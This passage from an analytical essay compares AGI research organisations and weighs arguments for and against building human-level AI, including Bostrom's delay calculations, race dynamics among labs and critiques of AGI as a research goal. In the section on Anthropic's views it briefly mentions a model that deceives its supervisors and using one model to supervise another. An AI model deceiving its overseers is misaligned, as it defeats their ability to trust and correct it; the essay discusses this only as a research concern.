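George stresses the advantage of patience. He told Forbes that start-ups have to think about the next round of funding and the demonstration that will secure it. Astera's *Neuro-AI* promises researchers that they will not need to raise money, make a profit or publish results. (The promise about publishing seems inconsistent with the Open Science Policy, and presumably means freedom from academic pressure to publish.) But projects that don't depend on the market can still face deadlines. The Human Brain Project had to satisfy reviewers and renew its funding in stages, and its founders had won that funding with a promise they could not keep. Researchers at the Beijing institute may have many years to work, as long as the state's priorities do not change.

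Dependence on one donor also gives researchers fewer ways to challenge a project's direction. The critics of the Human Brain Project could complain to the European Commission, which controlled much of the money, and the project's own board then set up a mediation process that largely upheld their complaints. If Astera's neuroscientists came to believe that McCaleb was backing the wrong idea, they could argue with him or leave. But a single donor can change course quickly, while the European project needed a public protest and months of mediation.

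None of these projects can match the leading companies in computing power. Astera's $1 billion is roughly $100 million a year. Flourish raised five times that annual amount in one round, and Safe Superintelligence has raised far more. If human-level AI mostly requires bigger versions of existing systems, the non-profits have already lost. They have a chance if it requires a new idea that a small team can test with little computing power, as Obelisk did in its grid world. Someone would still have to build the large version, and Astera's open licences would let any company do so without asking or paying. Supporters of public science might be content with this, but Astera would have hastened AGI without having much say in how companies built or used it.

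The same companies can outbid non-profits for staff. QOSHE reports that Astera cannot match the pay at OpenAI and the big technology firms, so it looks for researchers who care about the mission. This has had some success, as both George and his research lead, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, came from Google DeepMind. George had earlier founded Vicarious, a brain-inspired AI company, which Google's parent Alphabet bought before he left for Astera. WBAI is less exposed to this competition because its researchers already work for other employers, but that also means it cannot tell them what to work on.

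Openness has the clearest benefits and the most serious risk. It lets outsiders check the work, spares them from repeating it and prevents one firm from keeping it to itself. About half the projects in the 2020 census published their code, which Fitzgerald and colleagues saw as a problem for policymakers because it makes AGI research available to anyone anywhere. A program cannot be recalled once thousands of people have copied it. Goertzel favours wide distribution because he distrusts concentrated control, and he is generally optimistic about how superintelligence would behave. Yet he told Shapira that he had tried to convince himself that even a nasty superintelligence would probably become compassionate, and had not quite succeeded. Open release is hard to justify without some such belief, because it also gives the system to people who would start it off badly.

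Astera requires its staff to publish everything as soon as it is ready for reuse, but it also says that it carefully evaluates the implications before releasing code or results. The policy allows exceptions for sensitive data, which the head of open science considers case by case, and sets no test for when a research result is too dangerous to release. The lack of a test hardly matters for software that plays against zombies on a grid, but it would matter a great deal if George's team succeeded. By then, a researcher with a result ready to publish, or a donor who had spent a billion dollars on openness, would not be the best person to devise the test.

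The table compares the five arrangements.

| | Astera Institute | Whole Brain Architecture Initiative | Beijing Institute for General AI | Human Brain Project | OpenCog and SingularityNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Laboratory inside a private foundation | Coordinating non-profit | State-backed institute | Public consortium, 2013–2023 | Foundations tied to a crypto network |
| Who pays | Jed McCaleb's fortune: over $1 billion for AGI, at least $600 million for neuroscience | Corporate supporters, small donors and the researchers' employers | Chinese national and city governments | European Union (€406 million of €607 million), governments and partner institutions | Token sales and network income |
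| Who employs the researchers | Astera | Mostly universities and companies | The institute, with some joint university posts | Universities, hospitals and research centres | The foundations and related companies, plus volunteers |
| Who owns and publishes the results | Astera owns them and publishes outside journals | Contributors own their work; WBAI shares maps and standards | Usually the employer; staff publish papers with university partners | Partner institutions; much of it open on EBRAINS | Open-source code that anyone may reuse |
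| Who can stop the work | In practice, McCaleb | Each employer, for its own staff only | The state | The European Commission, by ending the funding | Nobody entirely; the foundations can stop paying staff |
| Results | A planning agent in a grid world; early neuroscience programme | A design method and partial brain maps | Tong Tong and the Tong Test | Brain atlas, EBRAINS and brain-like computers, but no simulated human brain | An AGI software framework and a marketplace for AI services |

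## The case for building human-level AI directly

McCaleb and Yamakawa want human-level AI partly for what building it would teach us about the mind. The leaders of the largest laboratories talk more about what it could do for everyone. Some supporters add that people will die while the world waits for it. Others, including several who fear the technology, think that someone will inevitably build it and that a careful organisation should lead. Some also argue for stating the goal openly, because nobody prepares properly for something they won't admit to building. A person can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and people who accept different ones often want different things to happen next.

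### The benefits of one general system

In 2010, Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors with a two-step business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. According to McDowell (2026), the investors were confused, but Hassabis meant it and thinks the plan has gone extremely well.

The plan assumes that progress is slow in fields as different as cancer and battery research because both have too few skilled people to do the thinking. A machine that could think as well as those people in any field would relieve the shortage everywhere at once. A specialised tool, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps only the researchers who need that information. If the general machine was also cheap to copy, and did more good than harm, it could be worth more than a collection of specialised tools.

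Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most detailed version of this argument in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, which he thinks has too many science-fiction associations. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that they could make 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology in five to ten years.

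A small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, have driven much of the progress in biology, and the same few researchers often made several of them. Amodei takes this as evidence that talent is scarce and that more of it would produce more discoveries. He wants AI to do the whole of a biologist's job, including choosing the experiments and directing the people or robots that carry them out, so the system has to be general. A program that only analysed other people's data would leave most of that job to humans.

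The case depends most on the premise that a shortage of thinking holds these fields back. But cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and laws and habits slow change. Amodei accepts these limits, so he predicts a roughly tenfold acceleration rather than a thousandfold one. He argues that many of them can be overcome with intelligence, given time. For instance, trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so a drug with a large effect would need a shorter trial. He is less confident about poverty, where corruption and bad government may matter more than a lack of ideas.

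Hassabis makes larger claims with less supporting detail. In a July 2026 essay, he wrote that AGI would likely have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. He also hopes it will help explain the nature of time and gravity. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), he told his Google colleague James Manyika that physicists have made little progress on these subjects in more than fifty years, partly because the questions are so complex.

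Even if all of this is right, it shows only that AGI would be good to have. Whether to build it also depends on the chance of a disaster and on how much waiting would reduce it. OpenAI (2015) acknowledged the danger when it announced itself, saying that the possible benefit of human-level AI was hard to fathom and the possible damage equally hard to imagine. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later argued that because the upside is so great, stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable. Someone who wanted to wait thirty years could agree, since this argument opposes only a permanent stop.

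Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants development to stop, made a similar complaint about Hassabis's essay. Hassabis had written that experts disagree about what will happen. Soares replied, as Mowshowitz quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, that they disagree over whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. A reader would need to know which estimate is right before deciding that the benefits justify the attempt.

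Amodei replies that he spends most of his time on the dangers because he sees them as the only obstacle to a very good future. Hassabis calls for "cautious optimism" and wants an American standards body to test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Both replies address how to build AGI, but neither explains why anyone should build it now or why less general systems would not bring most of the same benefits.

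Supporters also disagree about which benefits they want. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but the company says in *Built for broad benefit* that a future in which machines do everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The philosopher Stephen Cave writes in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) that if AGI is going to transform society, society must deliberately decide which transformations it wants.

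Cave's essay was among the first publications of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for research and debate that Google DeepMind launched on 16 September 2026. Its three directors, Hassabis, Manyika and Legg, wrote that this was a critical moment to ensure that the benefits of AGI "far outweigh any risks" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). They define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and expect the remaining gaps to close soon, so their founding essay largely assumes that AGI will arrive. They say they set up the Institute because society needs a broad discussion before it can agree on what to do (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). That is a good reason to hold a debate, but it leaves open whether Google DeepMind would stop developing AGI if the debate concluded that it should.

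### The cost of delay

About 60 million people die every year. If AGI would have cured what killed many of them, each year of delay in building it means an enormous number of preventable deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, has worked on calculations of this kind for over twenty years, and the answer changes completely depending on whose lives he counts.

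"Astronomical Waste" (2003), a paper about advanced technology in general, starts from the number of people that the nearby universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has something like 10¹³ stars. With ten billion people around each, it would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each lived for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10²³ potential lives.

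Bostrom concluded from this argument that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument seems to overwhelmingly favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. On this reckoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

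Bostrom's 2026 paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", counts only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since everyone alive today will die of something if medicine doesn't improve. His simplest model has three quantities. Let m be the number of years an average person has left without superintelligence, L the number they would have if it went well, and p the probability that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises average life expectancy if

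(1 − p) · L > m, or equivalently p < 1 − m/L.

Bostrom assumes that people would live about 40 more years on average without the machine. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep them as healthy as young adults in rich countries are now. At that group's yearly risk of death, they would live about 1,400 years on average. On these assumptions, people who cared only about living longer should accept the machine as long as its risk of killing them was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

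The break-even risk depends almost entirely on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If it only doubled the years people have left, from 40 to 80, the break-even risk would be 50%. If it added ten years, which would still be a great achievement by the standards of medicine, the figure would be 20%. The argument against delay therefore works only if AGI more or less defeats ageing before most of the people now alive have died.

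The model also compares building now with never building, a choice hardly anyone faces. The practical question is whether to wait another year. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so with a year's delay that share of people would miss whatever superintelligence would bring. When the overall risk is low, waiting is worth it if the extra year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A one-point reduction in risk then justifies about sixteen months of delay, compared with ten million years in "Astronomical Waste".

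Bostrom's fuller models account for the pace of safety research, the better quality of life that advanced AI might bring, and a preference for sooner years of life over later ones. Waiting helps most when the initial risk is high and research is steadily reducing it. If research is making no progress, people die during the delay and the risk doesn't fall. In many of the scenarios he models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn more from the finished system than from speculating about it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

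The obvious objection is that Bostrom gets this answer by leaving out everyone not yet born. A parent who would accept a 20% risk of death for a much longer life might not accept the same risk for the whole human future. Bostrom doesn't claim otherwise. He presents the 2026 paper as an analysis from one moral standpoint, not as his complete view, and the earlier paper shows what happens when future people count. Anyone who quotes the 97% as a reason to hurry needs to explain why future people shouldn't count. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, which a patient gives but most of the people whose lives are at stake here have never been asked for.

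### Careful hands

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he continued, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. It contains most of the argument in two sentences, though the full version needs four premises:

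1. Somebody will build human-level AI, whatever any one careful organisation does.
2. The organisations at the front have a large say in how safe it is.
3. A careful organisation would use that influence better than whoever would otherwise have it.
4. By joining in, the careful organisation does not speed up the race so much that it undoes the good.

When OpenAI was a small non-profit with 60 full-time staff, it said on its mission page that being at the forefront would let it influence the conditions under which AGI is created. Its Charter adds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

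Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, made the case again in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), with more attention to why safety researchers need to work with the most capable models. They expected some of the worst problems, such as a model that deceives its supervisors, to appear only in very capable systems, so a researcher with a small model might have nothing to study. Some promising safety methods, such as using one model to help supervise another, also need capable models to work. Anthropic therefore states its purpose as helping the world get through the arrival of transformative AI safely, and building powerful systems is part of its method.

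The argument depends on the premise that somebody will build AGI anyway. If that is false, a careful organisation that builds AGI has created the danger it meant to reduce. But the premise becomes more likely to be true each time someone acts on it. DeepMind's success helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start a competitor. Dissatisfaction with OpenAI led to Anthropic, and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Each group could reasonably say that the others would carry on without it, but together they created a race in which careful organisations competed for the same chips and researchers.

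In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. This is the right kind of promise, because an organisation that only wants AGI to be developed carefully shouldn't mind who develops it. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. If two laboratories made such a promise and each considered the other reckless, both could go on racing.

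Anthropic's reply in "Core Views" puts more emphasis on restraint. The company had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing anything to the public, to avoid speeding up the competition. The founders also admitted that they did not know how hard safety would be. If the problem proved practically insoluble, they wrote, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others, so that the world could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. This makes Anthropic's argument conditional on the safety problem being solvable, which OpenAI's was not. A laboratory can join the race while hoping for evidence that would end it, but its investors may have less interest in finding that evidence.

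Safe Superintelligence tries to be careful by staying out of the market. In 2024 its founders wrote that it had one goal and one product, promising that no customer or sales target would distract the staff before the superintelligence was ready. They planned to advance its capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. OpenAI, by contrast, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developers should release weaker systems first and learn from how people use them, because otherwise the world may get only one chance to get AGI right. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman still calls this approach one of the most important things OpenAI has worked out. Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, has moved towards it too, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now cared more about releasing AI gradually and in advance.

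Gradual release gives people time to adapt, but it also shows competitors what is possible and brings in money for the next model. A laboratory that releases nothing avoids these effects but gives the public no warning of what it has built. Because "careful" in the third premise can describe either approach, two people can agree that careful organisations should lead and still disagree about which organisations those are.

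### Candour about the goal

Supporters of aiming directly at human-level AI argue that naming the goal helps an organisation prepare for reaching it. A company that drifts towards human-level AI through a series of better products may never discuss what to do when it gets there. An organisation that expects to build AGI can decide in advance what it will test for, when it will stop a training run and which results it will keep secret. OpenAI, for example, has promised to help a rival that is about to build AGI, which would make no sense if OpenAI did not say it was trying to build AGI itself.

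In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google (2025) introduced by saying that AGI could arrive within the coming years. The researchers argued that, with AGI approaching, developers could no longer put off working out how to control it, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). They described in detail how to prevent misuse and find dangerous capabilities early, and criticised the approaches of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reports. The plan gave outsiders something specific to criticise. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, told Fortune that the effort was admirable but that "much more is needed".

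The argument rests on the assumption that people who name a goal will plan for its dangers, but often they don't. Only a quarter of the projects in the 2020 census had dedicated safety work under way. Naming AGI as a goal is easy, and it can attract money and staff whether or not anyone plans for the dangers.

The argument also has a gap, because an organisation can expect AGI and plan for it without aiming to build it. A company could announce that its products might soon reach human level, prepare thoroughly, and hope to avoid it. The merits of Google DeepMind's safety paper would be the same if the company had no wish to build AGI. Supporters can answer that a laboratory aiming for AGI has more control over the order in which things happen. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for example, sets the condition that progress on safety must speed up relative to progress on capability. A laboratory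 can try to meet that condition by planning both lines of research together, while a company following its customers' requests will find it harder to meet. This answer is reasonable, but it supports coordinated planning more than it supports the goal of building AGI.

Stated aims can also change. In December 2015 OpenAI's founders wrote that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The sentence appears in this form in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and in the copy of the announcement published the same day in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015). The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". That could be an editing slip, but the changes in OpenAI's tax filings are harder to explain that way. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine annual filings and that the 2025 form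 no longer mentioned safety. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted that the new principles Altman published in April 2026 focus more on economic and social questions than the Charter did.

OpenAI says that its mission still includes building safe AGI and that only the wording has changed. In *Our principles*, Altman also promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, reasonably arguing that nobody can plan for such an unpredictable technology without revising their views. The journalists could catch these changes only because OpenAI had put its aims in writing, which a company without a stated goal never has to do. Candour therefore helps outsiders notice when a laboratory changes its aims, though it doesn't let them prevent the change.

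### Where the arguments pull apart

The argument for building AGI soon can conflict with the argument for having a careful developer build it first. Suppose a laboratory is close to AGI and a year ahead of its rivals, but its safety tests are giving worrying results. The first argument counts against waiting, since millions of people whom AGI might save will die in the meantime. The second favours using the lead to fix the problem, since having time for such work was the reason to get ahead.

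Bostrom's plan to move fast and then pause briefly and Safe Superintelligence's promise to go as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead are both attempts to combine speed with safety. But a pause at the end requires a lead, and a lead disappears when everybody hurries. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that a slower transition would be easier to make safe and that the laboratories would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Hassabis's standards body could coordinate such a slowdown, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before it goes further.

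Amodei has argued on both sides of this divide. In 2024 he described a century of medical progress compressed into a decade, and on 12 September 2026 he called on the industry to slow the release of frontier models without pausing. Constantin reports that Legg called the proposal "worth considering". Amodei's two positions are consistent if he thinks a modest delay would make AI much safer, but not if he also treats every month of delay as a disaster. The calculation of sixteen months per percentage point suggests that even a small gain in safety would justify a modest delay.

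The arguments differ most over a ban. If governments agreed on a worldwide halt and could enforce it, it would no longer be true that somebody will build AGI anyway, so the argument that careful developers should build it would give no laboratory a reason to continue. Anthropic's founders said in "Core Views" that they would want something like this if safety proved impossible. Someone persuaded by the argument against delay, who counts only people now alive and expects AGI to defeat ageing, would still object to a permanent halt because it would leave everyone on Earth with an ordinary lifespan.

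## The case that it is the wrong goal for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that aiming for AGI makes it harder to choose good research goals. Sixteen researchers from universities, non-profits and companies, including Google and Hugging Face, wrote the position paper for ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It disputes the view that AGI is a sensible goal, which is shared even by laboratories that disagree about how fast to build it or who should build it first. The paper does not claim that AGI is impossible, and it deliberately leaves the term undefined.

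In their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal to ideas they consider dangerous. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing worthwhile goals, and think that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

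People who use the same word can seem to agree on a goal they have never discussed. The paper calls this the illusion of consensus, and gives as examples news stories and marketing that treat AGI as something everyone understands. The researchers object to making a contested word a goal without arguing over what it means. They don't object to contested words in general. Privacy is contested too, and some scholars think the arguments over it are useful because they let its meaning change along with technology. Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen, once worked for a company that made assistive technology. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, she says the goal there was to help people, and that the pursuit of AGI pushes such goals aside.

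A vague goal can also "supercharge" bad science, because almost any result can count as progress. One group presented a model's ability to link particular objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination" without, according to the paper, considering whether it matched the human faculty. The paper also criticises experimenters who explore many ideas and then write up the successful one as if they had set out to test it. Suppose a team tries 20 useless changes to a model, each with an independent 5% chance of looking like an improvement. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 5% if the team had named one change in advance.

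Machine-learning researchers also make these mistakes when they aren't working on AGI, as Borhane Blili-Hamelin acknowledged to Hendrix. The paper claims that the goal of AGI makes the problem worse. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare AGI research with the rest of the field.

Researchers fall into the trap of presuming value-neutrality when they treat a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. The formula mentions no human purpose, but the weight it gives an environment depends on the length of the environment's shortest program, which depends on the programming language. A hospital ward would have a weight of a half in a language with a one-bit command for it, but a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero, in a language that needed 10,000 bits to describe it. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General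 Intelligence?* (2025), which defends AGI as a rigorous field of research, notes that the right choice of underlying machine can make any software agent optimal by this measure. Whoever makes that choice is deciding which abilities count, so the criticism applies even to a purely mathematical definition.

A research goal can win support through luck or money. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that neural networks took off in the 2010s partly because hardware that suited them happened to be available, which she called the hardware lottery. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend this idea to a goal lottery. One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which puts market value first without showing that this would most benefit science or society. Another is the pursuit of record scores on popular benchmarks, which brings researchers money and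 reputation even when the scores are a poor guide to real use. Researchers can also miss good ideas this way. They neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which relied on hand-written rules.

Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that creates more work later. By analogy, developers take on generality debt when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality", including performing many tasks, being trainable for any task and coping with unfamiliar data. A developer who promises a general system may not have chosen any of them. Mitchell says companies make a similar mistake with training data when they gather newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and call the mixture general without deciding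 what should be in it. She says this leaves them unable to make reasonable predictions about how the system will behave.

The sixth trap, normalised exclusion, concerns who gets to choose the goal. The paper's example of what can happen when developers leave out the people a product affects is photo software from several large companies that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after users first reported it. For AGI, the paper cites press reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two companies had set a threshold for a technology that was supposed to be for everyone. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the same figure as evidence of a straightforwardly commercial logic. AI researchers also exclude experts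 in other fields when they claim to be able to replace doctors or lawyers without consulting any. Most universities can't afford the computing power to try something different.

### What the critics would do instead

The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should describe their goals in highly specific terms. They should pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by sharing computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. They should also let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label data.

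Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also reject the proposal to keep AGI as a goal but define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and they admit that such work might avoid the traps. But they give three reasons against keeping the goal. First, people often want AGI as a goal because they want one large vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the term has so many utopian and dystopian associations that a careful definition will not stop the hype. Third, a grand technical goal makes researchers lose sight of what people need. If the field must have a single goal, they write, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

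That last proposal is hard to reconcile with the researchers' first recommendation. "Benefit human beings" is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already says that its AGI should benefit all of humanity. The researchers answer that there are well-established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers, and democratic ways to argue about the public good. But those checks work only after someone has decided which patients to serve and which needs to meet. Similarly, a laboratory can choose specific tests for AGI once it has settled on a definition.

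The paper's objection to a single vision is stronger, but it applies to the field as a whole, which can have many goals while some laboratories pursue AGI. McCaleb, whose own goal is AGI, also makes a pluralist argument when he says he funds brain-like AI because nearly all the money supports one approach. The objection is a good reason not to spend most of the world's AI money and computing power on one goal, but a much weaker reason for any particular laboratory to give that goal up.

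### The ideas behind the goal

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping movements whose members variously want to enhance the human body and mind, settle space, reason better, do as much good as possible or protect the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI came to be a dominant goal in AI.

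Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gebru and Torres trace the seven TESCREAL movements through transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They point to overlapping membership, a preoccupation with IQ, and a shared expectation of either paradise or apocalypse. They also argue that billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have paid for much of the research on AGI.

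In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that people in these circles share assumptions, such as that AI will strongly shape the future. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both believe in elections. Many people also accept one of the seven ideas and reject others. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

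Even if Gebru and Torres have the history right, it doesn't show that the goal is wrong. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and medical researchers rightly still use both. Whether AGI is a good goal depends on what would happen if people pursued it. The history also doesn't fully explain the goal, since McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a programme for human-level AI in 1955, decades before effective altruism or longtermism existed. The history can still help researchers find mistakes. If admirers of IQ tests shaped the idea of general intelligence, someone should check whether tests for AGI reward a narrow set of academic skills, and the result would be evidence about the goal.

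### Testing a system with no fixed purpose

The engineering argument doesn't depend on this history. Gebru and Torres write in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard methods, but that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". An engineer testing a lift knows the maximum load and how people will use it, but nobody can list the operating conditions of a machine meant to do anything.

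One possible reply is to test a general system on tasks its developers could not foresee. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes that a judge design several days of computer work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The machine would pass if it did the work as well as a skilled person.

Testing a system on a sample of tasks could be a good way to measure its ability, but it is a poor way to establish safety. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a system that passed all 300 tests in a trial might still fail one time in 100. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same 95% confidence would take about three million tests. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the system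 will face. Drawing that sample requires knowing what those tasks are, and Gebru and Torres say this information is missing.

A defined purpose doesn't guarantee good testing. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool built only to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses this example to show how hard it is to anticipate the conditions in which people will use a system. The narrow purpose did let outsiders count the missed cases afterwards and show that the tool had failed.

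A user can also give a general model a defined purpose. A hospital, for example, might use and test one only for drafting discharge letters. The engineering argument therefore applies less to the model than to how people use it. It is strongest against a company that offers one system to everybody for almost everything, as the leading laboratories do with their chatbots. It is weaker against research on general systems that nobody outside the laboratory can use, provided the laboratory can contain them. Developers can also test for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but they will find only the dangers they look for.

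Gebru and Torres also object to the energy that large models use, and to companies that call themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products. These objections may be fair, but they would apply equally to a company that built the same models without aiming for AGI.

### Vague goals that have worked

Organisations often make progress towards goals that they can't define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that a research department can set an ill-defined goal and still find reliable ways to pursue it. It suggests that DeepMind is making meaningful progress towards whatever it means by AGI.

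The history of AI offers some support for the view that pursuing an ambitious goal produces useful results along the way. McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp for his work on AI, and the team that built Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s, devised a method programmers still use to find the shortest route. Hassabis set up DeepMind to solve intelligence, and it produced AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

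AlphaFold also supports the critics' case. Its designers had a precise target, a regular contest in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. After each contest they knew how far off they had been. The goal of AGI may have attracted the money and the staff, but the team could judge its progress because it also had this specific goal. Critics can argue that the team could have pursued the specific goal without aiming for AGI, while supporters can reply that DeepMind might not exist without that larger aim.

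Grand goals have also led researchers to promise too much. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) recalls that American funding fell sharply after a critical report in 1966, and British funding after another in 1973. Both reports contrasted great enthusiasm with poor results.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) finds that mathematics has no official list of goals, and argues that this mattered little because the goals used to go together. A mathematician who proved a hard theorem usually understood it and could teach it to students. An AI system that produced thousands of correct proofs which nobody understood would break that connection. The paper warns that if mathematicians push too hard on one or two goals, they may stop advancing the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make much the same complaint about benchmarks, where a high score was a fair sign of useful ability until laboratories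 began to aim at the score itself.

### Definitions that researchers can measure

Defenders of the goal have also made it less vague. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 a score well short of AGI. A company that claims to have reached AGI by that definition can now be proved wrong, which answers much of the complaint that nobody could test such a claim.

The goal of human-level AI doesn't settle which definition to use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those based on levels of capability, psychological abilities or the efficient learning of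 new skills. It couldn't be judged under the economic definitions without evidence about jobs. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more a demonstration than a finding, but the result is hardly surprising because the definitions measure different things.

Who sets the definition also matters. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the companies' definitions political instruments and recommends treating AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that the winning company can announce. Aguilera Briones wants anyone assessing a definition to ask who wrote it, who profits from it and who may change it.

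Bender and Hanna, who present a podcast on AI hype, are more dismissive. In December 2025 they said that a new paper on AGI had tried to "paper over" the objection that AGI has no defined scope. They have a point about safety, because an engineer can't learn from a list of abilities how people will use the system. But their criticism is too harsh as a verdict on all such work, because a measurable definition lets outsiders check a company's claim, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask in their first recommendation.

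The choice of definition may matter less as systems improve. A middling system can meet a lenient definition and fail a strict one, but a machine that could learn and do anything an expert can would meet nearly every definition in use. Aguilera Briones doubts that better systems will end the argument, because the definitions also reflect different views of what is valuable. He could be right about values, since people might all agree that a machine was AGI and still disagree about whether it had been worth building.

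### What progress has changed

General systems have improved faster than many critics writing in 2024 and 2025 expected. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argue that language models already qualify as AGI. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires ordinary conversation, the middle one olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem-solving, and the top one revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think current models meet the lower two, and that few humans would meet the third.

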